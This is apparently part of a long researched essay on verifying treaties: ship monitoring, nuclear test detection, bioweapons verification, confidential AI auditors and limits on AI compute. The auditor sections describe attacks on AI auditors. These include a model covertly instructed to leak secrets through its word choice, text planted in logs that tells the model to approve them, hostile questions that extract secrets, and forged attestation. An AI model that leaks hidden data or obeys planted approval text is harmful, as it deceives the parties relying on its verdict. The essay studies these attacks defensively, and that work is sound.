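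The teams' different standards explain much of the gap. Seguin and colleagues counted protected areas with any industrial fishing, across levels of protection that differ widely in what they forbid. Raynor and colleagues measured density, and only in areas that ban industrial fishing. In the strictest management category, Seguin and colleagues found that 80% of detections were untracked, but this percentage doesn't show how many detections there were. An area with ten detections in three years, eight of them untracked, would also score 80%.

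Both teams agree that position signals alone are a poor guide. In the study by Raynor and colleagues, AIS missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* notes that untracked vessels are also common in European Union waters. Ships longer than 15 metres must carry AIS there, so a missing signal means more than it would off a coast with no such rule.

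Satellites also miss boats between passes. Sentinel-1's two satellites covered most coastal waters about every six days. A 30-metre boat that spends one day in a closed area has roughly a one-in-six chance of being there during a pass, and the detector finds about 80% of boats that size, so the chance of detection is about 13% per trip. One of the satellites failed in December 2021, which cut that chance to about 7% until a replacement was launched three years later. In the repeated dilemma, a detection chance of about 11% per round was enough to sustain cooperation when there were no false alarms and the temptation to cheat was modest. But that result assumed the injured party knew whom to stop cooperating with, and a radar image doesn't show a boat's name or flag.

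Developers are now moving part of the image processing into orbit. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software on board a satellite that matches ships across successive images by how the group is arranged. In one pair of images of the sea off Dakar, it found 8 of the 10 matches that AIS confirmed, and it detected a ship without an AIS signal in both images. With only ten matches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The trial in orbit also covered only three pairs of images and used a length threshold of 60 metres, well above the length of most fishing boats. If the method holds up, a satellite could send down a short list of ships instead of whole images, and a patrol might get the list while the ships are still there.

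### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, but its organisation already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. They record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases, and send the data to a centre in Vienna. Parties don't declare tests, because the treaty allows none, so matching means working out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Most of these events are earthquakes.

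The centre's older method, Global Association, works through a grid of points covering the Earth. For each point, it gathers the signals that an event there could have caused and, if enough of them fit, adds the event to a list. Analysts then delete false events, correct locations and add events that the software missed. In tests from around 2010, roughly half the events on the automatic list were false, and it missed roughly three in ten of the events on the analysts' final list.

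Arora, Russell and Sudderth took a different approach in *NET-VISA* (2013). Their system looks for the set of events that best explains everything the network recorded, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | signals) ∝ P(events) × P(signals | events).

The first term on the right reflects how often events of each size occur in each part of the world. The second reflects how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance, how far arrival times tend to differ from predictions, and how much noise each station produces. The software tries adding, moving or removing an event, and keeps changes that make the overall explanation of the data more probable.

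This method can use the absence of a signal as evidence. Suppose that the signals at two stations fit an explosion at a certain place, but three other stations, each of which would pick up 90% of explosions that size, recorded nothing. If the explosion was real, the chance that all three missed it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. That makes it much more likely that the two signals are a coincidence.

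NET-VISA missed around 60% fewer events than the older system. If the older system missed 30 events in 100, NET-VISA would miss about 12. It also found real events that the analysts had missed. These complicate the scoring because the analysts' list normally serves as the answer key, so a real event that is not on it counts as a false alarm until somebody finds it in another network's records. By 2021 the centre was using NET-VISA as an extra source of candidate events alongside the older method, and analysts still decided what went into the final bulletin.

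The term for past events must be set carefully in a system that looks for breaches. A model that had learned only from earthquakes would assign almost no probability to an explosion in a region that never has earthquakes. Arora and colleagues guarded against this by assigning some probability to events anywhere on Earth.

Even a perfect list of events would not show whether someone had tested a nuclear weapon. Seismic waves can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but they can't show that an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive gas can provide that evidence if enough of it escapes and the wind carries it to a station. The treaty leaves the final judgement to its member states, and the centre supplies them with data and analysis.

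### Cameras in nuclear plants

The IAEA has more than a thousand cameras in nuclear plants, mostly aimed at places where fuel could leave, such as storage ponds and the hatches through which heavy transport casks pass. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 52,600 a year, and nearly all of them show nothing of interest. Inspectors have long used software that compares successive pictures and flags changes in a region they have marked. The software flags casks, but also irrelevant changes such as a flickering lamp or a worker with a ladder.

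The IAEA and several national laboratories have been testing neural networks that recognise particular objects, so that an inspector can search footage for casks rather than for any change. It is then fairly simple to check the footage against the operator's declarations. If the operator has declared that one cask left on Tuesday afternoon, the footage should show one cask leaving then and none at any other time. Suppose 1% of the year's pictures show some change and the cask appears in five. Change detection leaves the inspector with 526 pictures to look at, while a good object detector might leave ten or twenty.

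The most serious error would be a missed cask, because nobody looks again at pictures that the software has discarded. The risk grows when a network trained at one reactor is used at another with different camera angles, lighting and equipment. The footage is confidential, so outsiders can't measure the error rates as they can with public radar images. It seems sensible for inspectors to keep viewing a random sample of the discarded pictures, which would catch some misses and show how common they are.

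Unlike satellites, cameras also depend on the host country's cooperation. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. Better software couldn't help because there was no longer any footage to review, although the removal was itself a signal that everyone could see.

### An AI proposal for a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, provides much less information about compliance. It has no inspectors or sensors. Each year, states can choose to submit reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as laboratories and vaccine plants. A state with doubts about another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. If someone appears to have used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation.

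On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a surprise because the United States had shown little interest in verification since it rejected the 2001 protocol. A specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years wrote in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the passage took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech and that the White House published no accompanying plan.

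Two days later the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant". TASS reported that he wanted it documented, and Reuters reported that he thought it should be formalised internationally. His quoted remarks concern a general renunciation of biological weapons, which the convention already requires, and do not address using AI to check it. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) still thought the praise notable after years of Russian disinformation about American-Ukrainian laboratories.

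Fluegel found specialists divided between strong scepticism and enthusiasm about AI's usefulness, but none expected it to fill the gap alone. He advised worrying less about the remark's technical content and using it to draw Washington back into the talks. He suggested offering poorer countries American AI tools to help with their biomedical research and reports.

American officials gave more detail at a side event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help states to complete their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an outbreak early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. The Trench reported that the officials avoided an audience member's question about how to make sure that AI worked for verification. The United States did not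 submit a working paper to that month's talks.

Those talks take place in a working group that the member states set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention, including its verification. The group decides by consensus and met again from 17 to 21 August 2026. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened that session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. In the daily reports by CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the American contribution on verification consists of questions about the words "legally-binding" and includes no proposal for an AI system. India asked that any arrangement apply equally to all members.

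A small group led by the Netherlands worked on the verification text. By the last day, delegates had agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs about what future verification talks might cover, but the session as a whole produced only a short procedural report. About 93.5% of the draft final report had formal or informal agreement, but none of it is binding until the members adopt the whole report. A revised draft went out on 27 August, and consultations were to continue until the last session, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

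If states succeed in December, the draft would set up another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones, but it would not itself create a verification system. States would probably have to agree in that group on any official role for AI in checking this treaty.

### Why the evidence is so ambiguous

Article I of the convention prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list banned objects, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what the people there mean to do with it. Work that has both peaceful and hostile applications is called dual-use, and in biology it includes most of what an outside observer might be able to detect.

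The equipment needed for a biological weapons programme also has legitimate uses. Fermenters grow bacteria and dryers turn them into powder, but makers of vaccines, probiotics and biological pesticides buy both. A chamber for exposing animals to airborne pathogens is more suspicious, but a defence laboratory also needs one to test vaccines against inhaled anthrax. Quantities are less helpful than they are for nuclear material. Bacteria multiply, unlike plutonium, so a state can grow a large stock from a small sample, then destroy it and clean the room before inspectors arrive.

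Both a laboratory's publications and a sudden halt in them are hard to interpret. A paper on how a virus evades immunity might be a step towards a better vaccine or towards a virus that defeats the existing one. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that software could flag a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing. That would be a reason to ask why, but the laboratory might have lost its funding or its best scientist, or signed a contract with a drug company that wants secrecy.

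Purchases occasionally reveal a weapons programme. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, when its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. The excess was too large to explain by peaceful use. Iraq could not account for it, and in 1995 admitted to having had an offensive biological weapons programme. The Security Council had also given the inspectors extraordinary powers after the Gulf War, and they could demand explanations on the spot.

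The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what made that clue different:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | weapons programme) / P(evidence | peaceful work).

Suppose that 1 in 100 facilities of a certain kind hides a weapons programme. If 80% of the hidden programmes and 60% of the peaceful facilities buy a large fermenter, the ratio is 1.33. Seeing the purchase raises the probability of a weapons programme from 1% to only about 1.3%. Iraq's purchase of growth medium had a far higher ratio, because almost no peaceful buyer would have wanted that much.

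The best argument for using an AI system is that it could look for many weak clues at once. Ten independent clues, each with a ratio of 1.33, would raise the probability from 1% to about 15%, enough to justify a closer look. But the clues are seldom independent. A large, legitimate vaccine plant buys the fermenter, the dryer and the growth medium, hires the microbiologists and builds the high-containment laboratory. Once a monitor knows the plant is large, most of the other clues add little.

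### Leads for analysts, or verdicts

The case for AI as an assistant is fairly strong. States submit their reports in different formats and languages, and software could translate them, find omissions and compare them with previous years. The software could also draw on budgets, procurement notices, patents and public health records, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review article describes. If inspectors one day visit a site, AI analysis of satellite images could help them plan. None of this requires a new treaty obligation, and a wrong lead does little harm if an analyst reviews it first.

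DNA orders may be the most promising source of evidence. Many biotechnology projects begin with an order for custom DNA, which companies commonly screen against lists of dangerous organisms. AI models could look for harmful functions in sequences that resemble nothing on the lists. A sequence is better evidence of intended use than a fermenter is, although a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order some of the same sequences as a weapons program. A state could also avoid this screening by making its own DNA.

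Even an AI assistant would be limited by access to the reports. In 2025, 113 states submitted one, but 74 of them restricted theirs, so the public can read only 39. A system that relied on public data would generate most of its questions for countries that publish a lot and very few for those that publish nothing. Other member states can read the restricted reports, so the convention's support unit or a member government could run a system that uses them too. But many states would be reluctant to accept a system controlled by the United States or a single company.

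A verdict requires much stronger evidence. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, conclude that AI can add to analysts' work but can't replace human judgement in decisions with such serious consequences. But human judgement arguably has a poor record here, given the Soviet programme and Iraq in 2003. A person can't tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant at a distance either if the evidence fits both.

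That objection is right about the evidence, but people can gather more. They can question the other government, judge its reply and ask for a visit. They can also be made to explain themselves, which matters to an accused state. The Georgetown Security Studies Review article proposes that every AI alert come with its reasoning and a period for a written reply, followed by Article V consultations if doubts remain.

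There is also too little data to train or test a model that judges whether a country has a biological weapons programme. Paolo and colleagues could check their matches against 2.8 million radar detections of ships whose identity was nearly certain, and the developers of NET-VISA had years of events that analysts had reviewed. For biological weapons, there are only a handful of well-documented state programmes, most of them decades old, and no list of countries that everyone accepts as innocent. Even if a model recognised the Soviet programme in old records, we would not know how often it would wrongly flag a country with a large vaccine industry, or whether it would detect a small programme that relied on modern methods.

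The same gap limits what a trial could establish. The Georgetown Security Studies Review article proposes a voluntary one-year pilot that would use public information and existing reports. Its measures of success include more complete reports, the number of questions that states ask and resolve, and whether participants find the process fair. A pilot could meet all of these measures without anyone learning its detection probability. Organisers could estimate that probability roughly by planting invented programmes in the data, but the estimate would depend on how closely the invented programmes resembled real ones.

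## AI auditors that read secrets and report only a verdict

Suppose A wants to prove to B that an officer approved every major strike A's forces launched last year, as the November understanding seems to require. A's command logs contain the evidence, but they also contain targets, unit positions and response times, which A would never show a rival. A human inspector who reads the logs can't unlearn what they contain, so A needs a reader that reports only a verdict.

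Nuclear inspectors faced this problem long before anyone proposed AI for it.

### Checking a warhead that nobody may look at

Before inspectors can count a warhead as dismantled, they have to know that the sealed container holds a real one. Measuring its radiation could show this, but a full measurement would also reveal the warhead's design. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device called an information barrier. It is a closed box with a radiation detector and a computer inside and a few lamps on the outside. The computer compares the measurement with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or a red lamp.

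The host then suspects that the box stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspectors suspect that it shows a green light whatever the container holds. Each side wants to be the last to examine the box before use.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed doing without the computer. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In their example, A has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to B that both hold the same number without revealing that number. Say it is 37. Out of B's sight, A puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. B chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. B already knew that both counts would be 100 if A was honest, so B learns nothing about how many marbles were in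 the cups.

If the cups held 37 and 30, A could prepare buckets of 63 and 70 and hope that B paired 37 with 63 and 30 with 70. B's random choice would expose the trick half the time. After ten rounds with fresh buckets, A would escape detection about once in 1,000 attempts.

For warheads, the method uses neutrons instead of marbles. A neutron beam passes through the warhead into an array of detectors, whose counts form a picture of the inside. The host secretly preloads each detector with a count that, added to the count expected from a genuine warhead, gives an agreed total. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object. If the object matches the reference warhead, every detector ends near the agreed total and the picture is blank. If someone has swapped or removed material, a shadow appears in the picture.

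The random noise reveals nothing either, because the preloads contain noise of the same kind. A total count of 5,000 varies by about √5,000, or 71, however much of it came from the preload. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so there are no electronics to tamper with. The 2014 results came from computer simulations, but *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

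The method shows that two objects match, but not that the reference object is a warhead. Inspectors would have to establish that another way, for example by picking the reference themselves from a deployed missile. The method also needs an exact claim to test.

### Exact questions and loose ones

If A's logs were a table with a time of approval and a time of launch in every row, a zero-knowledge proof could work for them too. A would publish a hash of the table, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an entry. It would then prove that approval came before launch in every row of the table with that hash, without revealing any of the rows.

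Multi-party computation suits precisely defined questions whose answers depend on secrets from both sides. The parties each enter protected data, carry out the calculation jointly, and learn only the result. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two companies that want to know how many of their target age groups overlap, without revealing which groups they target. This takes little computing for five age groups, but the amount needed grows with the size of the calculation.

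Real logs are full of abbreviations and free text that someone has to interpret. An officer who typed "ok, go" may have been approving one strike or everything planned for that night. A language model can interpret such entries, but running one under multi-party computation is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites an earlier system in which a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes per token (a word or part of one). At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

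Confidential computing is much faster. A chip with this feature keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory, which even the machine's operating system can't read. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running:

attestation = Sign<sub>*k*</sub>(Hash(program), *n*).

Here *k* is a secret key protected by the chip, and *n* is a random number that B has just sent. B checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificates and uses *n* to rule out an old attestation. B then compares the hash with the hash of the program both parties agreed to run.

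A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that if the program is secret, B learns only that a program with that hash is running. The parties therefore need an auditor whose software both can inspect, even though the records it reads stay secret.

Shumailov and colleagues propose using an AI model as the trusted third party. They call this a trusted capable model environment. The model must retain nothing from one job to the next, the parties must be able to check and control what goes in and out, and the model must be good enough at the task for both parties to accept its answers. In early 2025, they considered all three requirements only partly achievable. They acknowledged that the resulting guarantees are weaker than mathematical proofs.

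| Method | Questions it suits | Cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | An exact claim about one party's data | Grows with the calculation, though checking the proof can be cheap | The mathematics |
| Multi-party computation | An exact calculation on several parties' data | Low for small calculations, about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | The mathematics and, in some versions, that certain parties don't collude |
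| Confidential computing | Anything an agreed program can work out | Typically less than 7% extra running time | The chip, its manufacturer and the program |
| Confidential AI auditor | Loosely defined questions about text, code or images | About the cost of running the model | The model's judgement, plus the chip and manufacturer if it runs on confidential hardware |

None of these methods can show that the data are true or complete. A language model is also not the best tool for every question. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether a network had been coloured so that no two linked points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, though a short program can do this task perfectly. It did better when it wrote a program to do the check, so an AI auditor should probably write one for any question that a program can answer exactly.

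### An audit from start to finish

A confidential audit of the command logs could go as follows.

1. A and B agree on the questions, the exact model, its instructions and the permitted answers. This includes a definition of approval. They can also try the model on invented logs with planted violations, and measure how many it finds.
2. They load the model into a sealed machine and check its attestation. Everything leaving the machine passes through a small filter that blocks all but the permitted answers.
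3. A supplies the logs, along with a hash of every file so that it can't rewrite one after seeing what interests the auditor. The auditor can request more. If an entry refers to a standing order, for instance, it asks for the order, which a fixed test would not do.
4. The auditor releases its verdict together with a grade for access, such as full, partial or obstructed. Without the grade, B couldn't tell a "yes" based on all the logs from one based on half of them.
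5. The machine erases the logs and everything the model derived from them. Shumailov and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee this, so operators might have to cut the power between jobs.

Erasing everything makes a verdict hard to contest, since nobody can look again at what the auditor saw. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) addresses this by having the auditor write a full account of its reasoning and encrypt it so that only the audited party, A, can open it. A could use that account to defend itself against a false alarm, but B could not use it to show that A had cheated unless A unlocked it, and between states there may be no court that can order A to do so.

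### What a verdict can give away

A verdict reveals something, even if it is only one word. An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of information, and *n* such answers carry at most

*n* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits.

One yes-or-no answer therefore reveals at most one bit, and twenty reveal at most twenty, though usually less. If both sides were already 99% sure the answer would be yes, it reveals about 0.08 bits on average. Adding the access grade raises the maximum to about 3.2 bits per answer, because three verdicts and three grades make nine possible results.

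A written report can carry far more information than a verdict. Five hundred words contain around 3,000 characters, or about 3,000 bits at a common estimate of one bit per character for ordinary English. A model secretly instructed to leak data could encode it in its choice of words, and a human reader would be unlikely to notice.

But even twenty-odd bits can reveal too much if B chooses the questions. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. Each yes-or-no answer about the position of a mobile missile launcher can halve the area left to search, so 24 answers can narrow it down to one square kilometre. Rowstron's design allows about 40 questions with four possible answers each, or 80 bits. That is far too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but enough to locate three launchers. The limit doesn't restrict what B can ask about, so A also needs a veto over the questions, which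 Rowstron mentions as an easy addition.

The limit also has to cover repeated audits. Twenty yes-or-no answers a month add up to as many as 240 bits a year.

### What researchers have built

Rowstron tested an AI auditor on 21 published codebases, treating the code as secret. The main question was whether each codebase implemented the system its research paper described. A second AI agent, acting for the party that wanted the check, broke this and four other broad questions into narrow ones. The auditor could answer each narrow question only with true, false, unsure or error. Each audit took 23 to 54 narrow questions and roughly 20 to 85 minutes.

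Rowstron then repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper, and the system rejected all 21 mismatches. This was an easy test, because the wrong paper described a completely different system, and a real cheat would submit something much closer. A harder test happened by accident when Rowstron's own draft described a limit on the number of questions, and the auditor detected that the code didn't yet have one.

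The system was less consistent on the three questions that were not about the paper. It changed 18 of its 63 answers (29%), even though the code was the same in both rounds. (Rowstron puts the share below 20%, which is right only if the total includes the 42 answers about the paper.) Some of these questions were partly matters of taste, such as whether the code was of production quality. But the system also changed 8 of its 21 answers on whether the cryptography was correct, and 5 of those 8 went from yes to no or the reverse. In the first round, it also judged one codebase to be complete and tested, but a coding tool with full access to the files found that they were empty skeletons.

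These audits were not confidential, because Rowstron emulated the secure hardware on an ordinary computer and Gemini 3 Pro Preview read the code on Google's servers. A company might accept sending its code to Google under a contract, but a rival state would not.

Duddu and He used real confidential hardware, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip, with much smaller models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their system gives free-text answers about documents that contain secrets. When they asked the unprotected models hostile questions, 49–100% of the answers repeated a secret verbatim. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked a secret. This reduced the share of leaking answers to 0–4%.

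Those figures count only secrets that an automatic detector had marked beforehand, so the true share could be higher, as Duddu and He acknowledge. Even at 4%, a rival could expect about one leak in every 25 hostile questions. For agreements between states, this is a good reason to have the auditor choose from a fixed set of answers rather than write free text. Speed was less of a problem. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, and checking an answer took about nine seconds, or 38 if it needed rewriting.

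Rowstron's prototype auditor could investigate but didn't run in a sealed machine. Duddu and He's prototype did, but it used smaller models that only answered questions about the documents they received. Duddu and He expect that adding larger models will be straightforward. It may be harder to build an auditor that investigates well and whose software both parties can inspect, since many of the most capable models are proprietary.

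The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design for this kind of test, in which the company keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps the test questions secret, so that the company can't prepare the model for them. But a government and a company that both want the test to work are hardly rivals, and neither has much reason to attack the machine.

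### Withheld and forged records

The hashes in the third step stop A from changing a file during the audit, but A can still leave files out or write false ones beforehand. For example, an army that kept a separate log for unapproved strikes and withheld it would pass the audit.

A could publish a hash of each day's log on the same day, so that it would have to forge any entries before knowing which dates B would ask about. This is routine, but it doesn't protect against an army that forges its logs every day. To detect that, the auditor needs evidence that A doesn't control. If B's radar recorded 212 strikes and A's logs list 200, the auditor could ask about the other 12. B would be reluctant to show A its radar data, because they reveal what its radar can see, but it could load them into the same sealed machine, and neither side would see the other's records. This method depends on how much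 independent evidence exists, and there may be very little for activity inside a building.

A could also run many audits and show B only the favourable ones, as Imamura warns a developer may do. If the auditor wrongly clears a violator 10% of the time, and its errors vary independently from run to run, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one clean result. The instability in Rowstron's results makes this a realistic worry. In principle, A and B can prevent it by specifying in the agreement which audits will take place, with B accepting no others.

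### Counterfeit machines and staged archives

A might connect B to an ordinary computer set up to look like a sealed one. Commercially available attestation is meant to prevent this, but its strength depends partly on trust in the hardware vendor, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. NVIDIA and Huawei have both implemented or announced versions of confidential computing, but Beijing is unlikely to rely on NVIDIA's signature, or Washington on Huawei's. The parties could run the audit on one machine of each kind and require the same verdict from both. This would make a false verdict harder to arrange, but A's logs would then pass through a chip made by B's side, a problem the information barrier also had.

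A genuine machine can also be given a staged archive, since it sees only the files that A sends. An auditor might notice that an archive is too tidy, or that its files refer to documents that don't exist. Tests of how well an AI system can do this are still mostly proposals. A might also plant text in the logs that instructs the model to approve them. Rowstron's system would keep a signed record of such an attempt, but might not stop it.

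### Hidden ways out

The filter on the machine's output is the most mature safeguard. Rowstron built one that passes only the four permitted answers, and such a filter can be short enough for both sides to read every line.

Information can still escape through timing. If an answer can take up to about 17 minutes and B measures the delay to the second, the 1,024 possible delays could carry another ten bits per answer. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but didn't build this. Duddu and He pad each answer to a fixed length inside the machine so that the time doesn't depend on the content. Power consumption and radio emissions can also carry information. Shielded rooms and separate power supplies are familiar precautions, but neither prototype included them.

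### Hardware in the wrong hands

Commercial confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from the software of the company that runs the data centre. Audits between states are harder to secure, because whoever hosts the machine can physically open it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states.

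A recent attack suggests that they were right. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, attached less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass as a sealed one. A could use this to forge the verdict, and B could use it to read the logs if it hosted the machine. Intel and AMD don't claim that their products withstand physical attacks of this kind.

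Shumailov and colleagues describe a more radical machine as a thought experiment. The model would be built into the chip, and the parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They would put the machine in a metal cage that blocks radio signals and wipe its memory by cutting the power. Nobody has built one for this purpose.

A cheaper precaution comes from arms control. The host supplies ten identical machines, and the inspectors pick one at random for the audit and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one of the ten, the inspectors have a 90% chance of opening it. This works well for simple electronics but is much less reassuring for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, where even careful inspectors could miss a small alteration.

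For now, guards and seals may have to make up for what the chips lack. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Both sides could guard the machine's room around the clock, so that neither could open the machine unobserved. A would have to let B's guards in, but the room could be in a neutral country, far from A's command posts.

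## Checking limits on AI development

In September 2026 David Sacks, a senior adviser to President Trump on AI, argued on Fox News against a deal with China to slow the most advanced AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. In May he had seen some common interests with China but expected talks to achieve little, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

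Part of this objection is a factual claim about monitoring, which researchers can test. A common proposal is a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. Very large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than copies of a program. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found ceilings in four of them, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. To check such a ceiling, a rival would have to do three things:

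- find any AI chips that the other country has not declared;
- show that the declared clusters run only the workloads declared for them;
- show that those workloads obey the rules.

A country could break the ceiling by using a hidden data centre, running an undeclared job in a declared data centre, or understating the size of a declared job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides the problem similarly. Its scheme covers only computing on thousands of high-end chips for several months, so it excludes smaller projects.

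### From a count of chips to a checked job

The scheme starts with declarations. Each country lists its AI chips and where they are, and inspectors visit the sites and count. They then compare the total with what the factories produced:

missing chips = chips produced − chips counted at declared sites − chips known to be scrapped.

New chips are the easy part. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is concentrated enough for monitors to follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. (China also makes AI chips of its own, so inspectors would need access to those factories too.)

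Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million missing. Even an account that is 99% complete would miss 202,000 chips, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The sites found in Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres hold only about 15% of the chips.

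Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap, a device attached to the cables between them, can record this traffic, and verifiers can look for traffic that no declared job explains. The operator won't let a rival read the data, so the recorder could publish only a hash of it and keep the data itself under seal. Both sides also have to trust the recorder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) seeks a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

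Verifiers can then re-run some of the declared jobs. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Verifiers choose two successive checkpoints, load the earlier one on a cluster that both sides have secured, and run the declared code on the declared data. The result should match the later checkpoint, but it may not match exactly even if the operator was honest, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The test therefore needs a tolerance, and a larger tolerance makes cheating easier. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool such a test is an open problem.

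Re-running a job also helps to show that it obeys the rules. Once verifiers know which model, data and code the operator used, they can count the operations or test the model for dangerous abilities. A zero-knowledge proof or an attested machine could keep the model secret. The parties still have to define the rule, for instance by agreeing whether a limit on training includes fine-tuning, which is additional training of a finished model.

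Verifiers can't find undeclared jobs by re-running the declared ones, but power meters and other physical sensors can help reveal them. If the declared jobs should have used 40 megawatts and the site drew 50, the operator has to explain the extra 10.

The last source of evidence is the people who work on a secret project. A large project needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might talk. If 200 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful if a government picks them for their loyalty and threatens their families.

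### How many jobs to re-run

Verifiers can't re-run everything, since that would take as much computing as the original work. If a share *p* of the jobs break the rules, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of jobs break the rules, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one violation. The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300, so a site with a million jobs needs about as many checks as one with 30,000. Rarer violations require more checks. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rules, verifiers need about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

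The calculation also assumes that verifiers recognise a violation when they re-run it. If they recognise only half of violations, 300 checks catch a cheat 78% of the time, and they need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

To find a single enormous training run, verifiers should sample computing time rather than jobs. If one forbidden run is hidden among 100,000 small jobs, a random sample of 300 jobs has a 0.3% chance of including it. But if that run used 5% of the site's computing time, 59 randomly chosen hours of chip time would have a 95% chance of including part of it. This method suits a ceiling on training runs because it is most likely to detect the large runs that the ceiling is meant to prevent.

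As with the command logs, the operator has to publish hashes of its job list and checkpoints before it learns which ones the verifiers will pick.

### What is ready and what needs research

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They grouped the available methods into six layers, each of which might eventually verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
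|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Some versions are already common | States don't trust each other's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
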